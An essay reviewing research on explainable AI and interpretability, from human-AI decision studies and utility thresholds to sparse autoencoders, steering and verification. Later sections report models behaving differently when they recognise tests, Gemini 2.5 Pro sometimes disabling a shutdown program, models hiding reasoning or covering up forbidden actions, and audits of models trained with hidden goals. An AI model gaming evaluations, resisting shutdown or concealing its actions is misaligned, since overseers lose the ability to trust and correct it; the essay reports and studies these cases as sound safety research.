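### An audit without human auditors

The third reanalysis, of sparse autoencoders, is really a simulation. Hullman and colleagues trained two language models, one on toxic online comments and the other on harmless ones. The auditor had to decide from a prompt and a model's continuation of it whether the model had learned from toxic comments. The explanation listed up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, each with a short description. The features improved accuracy by at most 0.04.

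Another language model, Qwen3-14B, played the auditor, so the result is not a behavioural value in the sense of the definition, which is about people. Qwen3-14B had also written the descriptions of the features, which might be harder for a person to use. Only the instructions for the condition with features told Qwen3-14B to act as a security analyst, and this could account for some of a difference as small as 0.04. Still, the task has an advantage over most audits because the researchers had trained the models themselves and knew the right answer.

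### Results from 106 experiments

Hullman and colleagues also cite a large review of decisions that people make with AI, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), but wrongly describe it as covering 370 studies. The review analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Many experiments supplied several effect sizes because they had more than one group or measure.

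Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). This loss was slightly larger when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27).

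Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to how well people and the AI did together. Which of them was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which an AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. Its help raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews, and from 81% to 90% at classifying pictures of birds. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

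These results don't directly measure the value of explanations, because they compare experiments that differed in many other ways. A newer review, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), compared AI support with and without explanations and found that explanations improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

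Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after each decision. Only ten papers included groups that received this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, from 148 effect sizes). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3, from 24 effect sizes), although the 95% credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

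This fits Hullman and colleagues' theory. Their ideal reasoner knows how features, predictions and outcomes are related, and most experiments give real people no chance to learn this. But none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and those with explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone. But so did those who saw only the AI's confidence. A positive result for a team with explanations and feedback is therefore not enough to show that the explanations helped.

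### Whose utility, and which state?

The framework needs a score for every outcome, and people may disagree about the scores. In the first version of their paper, Hullman and colleagues gave a biopsy on a sick patient 0 points, a biopsy on a healthy patient −100, and no biopsy −10, whether or not the patient was sick. With those scores, a doctor should do a biopsy only when the chance of disease is above 90%. The flag in the earlier example raises that chance only to 77%, so it would never change a decision and would be worth nothing. Most patients would probably object to scoring an unnecessary biopsy as ten times as bad as an undetected disease.

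Hullman and colleagues' example of a refused loan shows a different problem. The applicant's score depends only on how close a changed application comes to the desired prediction, not on how hard the changes would be. Advising a 58-year-old applicant to be 54 would therefore get a perfect score. They do mention an alternative in which the lender offers several options and the applicant decides whether they are worth the effort.

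People may also have good reasons to choose an option that scores badly. A commenter on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagines an AI that correctly advises a student against physics because she is likely to regret it. The AI explains that the physics department treats women badly, and some students might then choose physics out of indignation. The explanation has made their decisions worse by the chosen measure, but they may have cared about more than avoiding regret. Hullman replied that a fuller theory should cover cases where researchers have misspecified the decision problem.

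The state can be as hard to establish as the utility. If a doctor leaves a patient untreated, nobody may ever learn whether the patient was sick. For a task with chest X-rays, Hullman and colleagues had to infer heart problems from blood tests. An auditor who asks whether a bank's rule is unfair may have no such test, because people can agree on everything the rule does and still disagree about its fairness. Hullman and colleagues accept that their approach does not suit some decisions, such as whether to invest in an unusual start-up, where past data may be a poor guide.

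These are reasons to limit the framework to tasks with a checkable outcome, which still include finding a fault in a model and many medical diagnoses. For such tasks, writing down the utility helps even when it is wrong, because readers can correct it. A reader who thinks −100 is too harsh for an unnecessary biopsy can repeat the calculation with another number, which isn't possible with a claim that an explanation is useful to doctors.

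### Testing a whole class of decisions

Hullman and colleagues deal with uncertainty about the utility by testing many utilities at once. When the state is yes-or-no, such as whether a patient is sick, the main feature of a utility is the probability at which the best action changes. In the biopsy example, this threshold equals the score for leaving the patient alone. A doctor who gives that 0.3 points should do a biopsy when the chance of disease is above 30%. They use a proof that if one source of information does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well in every decision problem about that state.

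Suppose a second explanation flags only 60% of the sick patients, but also only 2% of the healthy ones. The best average scores would be:

| Threshold | No information | First flag (80% and 10%) | Second flag (60% and 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.422 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.585 | 0.583 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.744 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.825 |

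The first explanation is better for doctors who worry most about missing the disease, and the second is better for those who worry most about unnecessary biopsies. The ranking of the two switches at a threshold of about 0.52, so doctors who disagreed about the exact threshold but all put it between 0.3 and 0.5 could still agree to use the first.

Hullman and colleagues also suggest reporting the lowest theoretic value over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If this range is taken literally, the lowest value would always be zero. A doctor with a threshold of 0 biopsies every patient, whatever the records show, so even perfect information is worthless to them. The suggestion makes sense only if researchers first restrict the thresholds to those people might really have.

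The theory can also guide the design of explanations. Guo, Hullman and two colleagues developed a version of SHAP that accounts for what the information reveals about the true state, not only about the model's prediction. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), they report that it improved decisions more than an existing kind of explanation, but they have not yet tested it in real workplaces.

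Testing every threshold does not show whether a result for one task holds for another, because the state and the patients stay the same. Highlighted words were worth 0.10 for fake hotel reviews and almost nothing for beer reviews, though both tasks involve sorting short texts into two groups. Lai and Tan expected such differences to depend on how accurate the model is and what people already believe about the task. They left open whether any general theory could predict the differences. Until one can, researchers should test a method on at least one task where the model is better than its users and one where it isn't before claiming that the method helps people decide.

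## Whether understanding needs a further goal, and whether goals need explanations

Sokol and Flach judge an explanation by whether its audience understands something, while the critics who demand a stated purpose ask what the understanding is for. These standards can give opposite results. Suppose a 70-year-old loan applicant learns how many points the bank's formula takes off for age. The applicant now understands the refusal, but can't become younger and has nothing to contest if the law allows the rule. Suppose the bank also gives every refused applicant the phone number of an employee who corrects mistakes in its records. Some callers would get their loans, but none would understand the formula any better.

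Páez treats successful use of a system as the test of understanding it, which would make the two standards agree. But the 70-year-old has no task to succeed at, and the callers succeed at theirs without understanding the system.

### Knowledge before uses

Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt basic science from their demand for a purpose. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone used them to encrypt messages, and a science of neural networks might also have to collect knowledge before anyone can tell which of it is useful. The exemption is reasonable, but it needs a limit, because otherwise any researcher whose method helps nobody could claim to have been doing basic science.

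Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, blame the field's confusion about goals on the mixing of two research cultures, which they call BLUE and RED. BLUE explanations are for the people a model serves, such as bank customers or hospital patients, who read them once the model is in use. They should be simple, and they address legal duties, ethics and trust. RED explanations are for the people who build and check models, who read them mostly during training. They should be faithful and can be complicated, because their readers want to find faults or learn from the model and its data. The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find weaknesses.

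Biecek and Samek think researchers have neglected RED explanations. Their evidence is that highly cited survey articles from 2023 mostly discuss trust and users' rights. This shows what survey writers care about, but not what other researchers do. Three-quarters of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined claimed a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or improving its performance, and both of these are RED goals.

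The split does help explain why some requests for user studies are misguided. A test on inexperienced medical students may mislead if the tool is for expert radiologists, and the bank's customers will never see a tool made for developers. But some purposes belong to both cultures. Biecek and Samek put auditing under RED and ethics under BLUE, so checking the loan formula for age discrimination falls under both. They also cite the paper with the wolf and husky experiment as an influential example of RED work, although it has "Why Should I Trust You?" in its title and the experiment counted how many students trusted the classifier. They accept that some applications won't fit the split, but defend having only two categories because people can remember them.

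The demand for a purpose also applies to RED explanations. Biecek and Samek call a method good "if it provides a (measurable) benefit", whoever receives it. For debugging, the benefit might be the number of faults a developer finds. It is much less obvious how to measure the benefit of knowing how a model works.

### What a purely scientific claim can get wrong

A claim about a neural network can be false even if nobody has a use for it. Take the bank's language model that reads covering letters, and suppose a sparse autoencoder has found an internal feature that researchers label "irregular employment". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about such features with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to the bank, its three rungs are:

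1. Association: the feature is active more often in letters from applicants whom the model refuses.
2. Intervention: suppressing the feature lowers the refusal rate over a set of letters.
3. Counterfactual: for one particular applicant, suppressing the feature would have turned the refusal into a loan.

Each rung needs stronger evidence than the one below. Someone could predict refusals from the feature even if it had no effect on them, because an earlier part of the network might both activate the feature and cause the refusal by another route. Intervening on the feature can rule this out. But even if suppressing it lowers the refusal rate, the feature may not be the only route to a refusal, and the result may not hold for other kinds of letters.

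Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify with current methods. This seems too pessimistic for one model and one letter, since anyone who has the model can rerun the letter with the feature suppressed. Interpreting the result is harder. If the feature also carries information about low income, suppressing it removes both, so a switch to approving the loan might have nothing to do with irregular employment.

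A researcher also has to rule out rival accounts. Joshi and colleagues compare this to examining two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Two different accounts of a network can likewise fit every test so far. For example, one sparse autoencoder may reconstruct a network's activity very well with one feature for speech and another for music, while a second might do just as well with features that each blend the two. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't establish that either set of features matches the concepts the network uses.

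Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about the internal workings of models in 50 papers, and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They counted ordinary verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims, though they accept that some researchers use these words loosely by convention. The figure is better read as a measure of careless wording than of false results.

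Prediction, intervention and ruling out rival explanations give pure research tests it can fail. These tests don't help much with deciding what to study. A network with billions of parameters has an enormous number of internal features, and a researcher could correctly predict the effects of suppressing many that nobody will ever ask about.

### Proxy tasks for a distant goal

This problem of choice has divided researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a neural network's internal parts compute. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to completely reverse-engineer networks. Their priority is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, "goes well". Since the AI systems they worry about do not exist yet,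 they choose an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and then a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

They reached this view partly through their own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they tried to improve the trade-off between rebuilding a network's activity accurately and using few features. They improved the numbers but could not say what a lower, non-zero error meant. They learned more by testing the prediction that a classifier built on a few of these features would cope better with unfamiliar data. It mostly didn't, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model knows facts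 about the person or thing being discussed.

Nanda and colleagues' main example of success comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour, and the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues stress that the researchers succeeded with only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

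The example shows that some goals don't require a complete account, but it doesn't show that understanding is unnecessary. Nanda and colleagues don't claim that it is, and one of their recommended proxy tasks directly tests understanding. In this task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. As in the audit that Hullman and colleagues simulated, the right answer is known from the start.

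A correct prediction can also serve as the task. In another of their studies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems on a computer after learning that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The model could have been protecting itself, but when the researchers read its written reasoning, it suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. If so, clearer instructions should solve the problem. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

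The pragmatic researchers and pure scientists both test an account by prediction and intervention. They differ mainly about when to give up. Nanda and colleagues advise anyone following their curiosity to set a time limit in advance and to drop a project if it can't yield a proxy task. They think the right limit varies, but their own team aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is working.

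Lindsey's team says it works differently, using objective tasks to check a finding at the end but rarely during the research. One project began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot presents to its users. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found a direction in the model's activity that tracked this character. The finding finally let them ask testable questions, such as whether keeping activity high along this direction made the model harder to trick. Under a strict two-week limit, they might have stopped too early.

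Nanda and colleagues accept that this project might have found nothing if it had started with a proxy task. They answer that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and gets to study new models before almost anyone else, so it is likely to come across something interesting. The point about access is convincing, but the one about judgement is harder to apply, since most researchers who spend a year on a fruitless question presumably thought their judgement was good too. People also write about the projects that succeed, so one good example is weak evidence of how often open-ended curiosity succeeds.

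### When a wrong account passes the test

In response to the pragmatic approach, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal.

Suppose the bank wants a warning whenever its language model detects irregular employment in a letter. A researcher builds a detector from the model's internal activity and tests it on 200 letters. Half are informal letters from freelancers, and half are formal letters from permanent employees. The detector sorts every letter correctly, but it could have picked up either irregular employment or informal writing, since both would produce a perfect score. If 40 of the next 100 freelancers write formally, a detector of informal writing will miss all 40. The researcher could have discovered this problem by including formal letters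 from freelancers in the test.

Joshi and colleagues mention failures of this type. Edits to facts stored in a model can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering can go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. They also cite the disappointing classifiers built on sparse autoencoders, but draw a different lesson from those results than Nanda and colleagues do. They blame training data that didn't determine which features should carry over to new cases, and would rather improve how researchers constrain and evaluate sparse autoencoders than drop them.

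The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Nanda and colleagues already tell researchers to look for ways a proxy could mislead them and to test on different kinds of data. Their example is a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a bad benchmark but miss real deception. And the bank doesn't need to rule out every rival account of its detector. If two accounts predicted the same output for every letter applicants ever wrote, it wouldn't matter to the bank which was true.

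The objection is strongest for future models, which nobody can test yet and where the pragmatic researchers most want their results to hold. More varied tests on today's models can't settle whether a technique will work on a model built differently. Joshi and colleagues instead want mathematical results that state when a method must recover the right concepts. These results have a similar problem because they depend on assumptions, for instance that the data contain cases in which one concept changes without another. If the assumptions are written down, researchers know what to check when a new model arrives, but they still can't check it in advance.

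### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known defender of the longer route. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its main focus over the previous year away from a long-term programme aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

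One reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that inspect models' internal activity directly have therefore become more urgent.

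Another reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that such investigations "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted", which is a question about understanding with a definite purpose. The team has also found it hard to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such translations, but Lindsey does not consider them dependable enough to be the main defence.

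*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) shows how a translation of this kind works and why it needs checking. One copy of a language model describes a piece of internal activity in writing, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activity accurately, but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, the two copies could develop wording that allows accurate rebuilding but means something else to a human reader. Joshi and colleagues worry about rival accounts of this sort.

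The descriptions turned out to be readable, and the researchers compared their findings with those of independent methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. AI agents given the descriptions also did better than agents with other tools at investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Because the researchers knew what was wrong with that model, this result is a better reason to believe the descriptions than a low rebuilding error.

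Anthropic's decision is evidence of what a company thinks will produce results soon, but only weak evidence that nobody can ever understand a network completely. The team has also kept some basic science among its aims. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, is far more optimistic. Many researchers believed that networks put unrelated concepts into single neurons when they run out of space, so they trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. Cammarata thinks they misread the early evidence, much of which came from an image model called InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

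Cammarata calls the essay's central claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, one of the main reasons for giving up on the ambitious programme disappears. But interpreting each neuron would not be enough, because an account of the network also has to predict what the neurons do together. Cammarata wants researchers to test such accounts with many automated experiments.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the area, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask, "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" They describe the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six approaches with different strengths, and think it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

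### Reaching the goal another way

Asking what an explanation is for can also lead to the conclusion that nobody needs it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued for this in *Against Interpretability* (2020). People usually want an interpretable model as a means to something else, such as justifying their reliance on its predictions or preventing discrimination. Krishnan thinks people overlook other ways to reach those ends when they describe the lack of interpretability as the problem. Words such as "interpretable" also have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes it hard to tell whether a technique has made a model interpretable.

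On this view, a bank can justify using its formula by showing that the people it lends to repay, and it can guard against discrimination by comparing its decisions on similar applicants. Some experiments support the general idea. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people who read one sentence about the model's accuracy did slightly better than people who saw a heatmap.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nearly 50 researchers including Haufe, proposes putting verification before post-hoc explanation. In verification, qualified experts follow an agreed procedure to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about how the system works inside. The researchers distinguish reliance from trust, which is a feeling of confidence. Reliance means depending on a system because it performs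 consistently, so someone can rely on a verified model without understanding it.

Their objection is narrower than the title suggests. They mainly oppose giving people post-hoc explanations of complicated models to win or adjust users' trust. They exempt inherently interpretable models and set aside the use of explanations for debugging. They even want technical analysis of models to continue, as long as researchers don't present it as an explanation of the real world.

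Part of their argument depends on defining explainable AI as building a second, simpler model to represent the first. They argue, much as Rudin does, that such a model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But this definition leaves out counterfactual explanations, which aren't second models and can be exactly true of the original model.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite Hoffman's study of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations. The systems that adapted to people through interaction helped them most, but were also the rarest. Afroogh and colleagues take this as a sign that the field has put its effort in the wrong place. The finding could just as well be a reason to build more interactive explanations, similar to the dialogue that Sokol and Flach recommend.

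### Two hundred pairs of applicants

The loan formula that takes off a point for every year of age above 50 is a good test of whether outcomes can replace explanations. Suppose an auditor has never seen the formula but finds 200 pairs of past applicants, one aged 40 and the other 60, with the same income, debt and years in the job within each pair. The bank lent to 120 of the younger applicants and 80 of the older ones.

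That is enough to reveal the discrimination. The members of each pair had the same values for everything the model uses except age, so age must account for the difference. Krishnan is right for this purpose, since the auditor didn't need importance scores or have to work out what a negative one meant.

Now consider what the result means for the older applicants. A 60-year-old loses ten points, so the pairs fall into three groups:

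| Score before the age deduction | Pairs | Applicant aged 40 | Applicant aged 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or more | 80 | loan | loan |
| 45 to 54 | 40 | loan | refusal |
| Below 45 | 80 | refusal | refusal |

The bank refused 120 of the older applicants, but only 40 of them lost a loan because of their age. The other 80 might still want the bank to abolish the rule, but abolishing it would not get them a loan. The auditor's report would give all 120 the same information, so an applicant could not tell from it which group they were in.

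To find out, somebody has to run that applicant's details through the formula with a different age. The 58-year-old applicant from the earlier example scored 41 and would have scored 49 without the deduction, so they have grounds for a complaint that could change the decision. Krishnan could reply that running a model twice is just another test, and that nobody has had to explain how the formula works. But the result of this test is a counterfactual explanation, and if the applicant understands it, it also meets Sokol and Flach's definition.

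Outcome tests are even less useful to someone whose records are wrong. If the bank has recorded an income of £30,000 for a person who earns £46,000, that one mistake among thousands of applications will hardly affect any measure of the model's performance. Afroogh and colleagues list contesting incorrect decisions as one aim of the explanations they criticise, but verifying the model as a whole doesn't serve that aim.

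The bank could still help this applicant without explaining anything. It could send each refused applicant a copy of its records and, like the employee on the phone, correct any mistakes. This would work well if there were only three numbers to check, and might be better than an explanation, which could leave out the incorrect one. But if there were 300 entries, many of them obscure, applicants would want to know which ones had affected the decision before they searched for old payslips. Alternatively, an employee could reconsider each disputed case without the model, which would also serve the goal, though the bank may not want to pay for it.

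### What outcome tests can miss

Verification also depends on testing the model under the conditions in which people will use it. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk would have looked accurate when compared with past outcomes. A trial could have revealed the danger of using it to decide whom to treat first, but only after some patients had gone without the care they needed.

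Afroogh and colleagues could answer that their experts would check predictions against medical knowledge as well as outcomes, and that any doctor would be suspicious of a model that treats asthma as lowering the risk of death. That is a good answer, but the doctor would first have to find out that the model treats asthma this way. Changing the asthma entry and seeing how the prediction changes would be enough to show it, but this check again produces a small explanation of the model. The doctor would also need a reason to test asthma rather than another entry in the patient's record.

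The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder for them. Behavioural tests gave a misleadingly good result because the model recognised them as tests, and more tests of the same kind would probably have confirmed the mistake. Lindsey's team got a different result by changing the model's internal activity. The rise to 8% is not conclusive on its own, since subtracting a pattern can have side effects unrelated to being tested, and Nanda and colleagues regard ruling these out as a central difficulty of such work. But without evidence from inside the model, an evaluator would have had much less reason to doubt the 0%.

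The bank's formula gives the same numbers the same score whoever submits them, so 200 pairs of past decisions could expose the age rule. But a language model that reads covering letters might respond differently to an auditor's invented letters if they all sounded invented.
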